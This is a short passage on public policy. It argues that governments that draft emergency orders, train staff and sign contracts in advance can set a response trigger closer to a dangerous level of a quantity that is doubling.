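Governments can also make their triggers easier to obey by preparing early. If officials draft the emergency order, train the staff and sign the contracts beforehand, a response that would have taken a year might take four months. If the measured level doubles every four months, the trigger could then be set at half of the dangerous level instead of an eighth. By that point the evidence would be stronger and false alarms rarer, and it would be harder to argue for moving the trigger.
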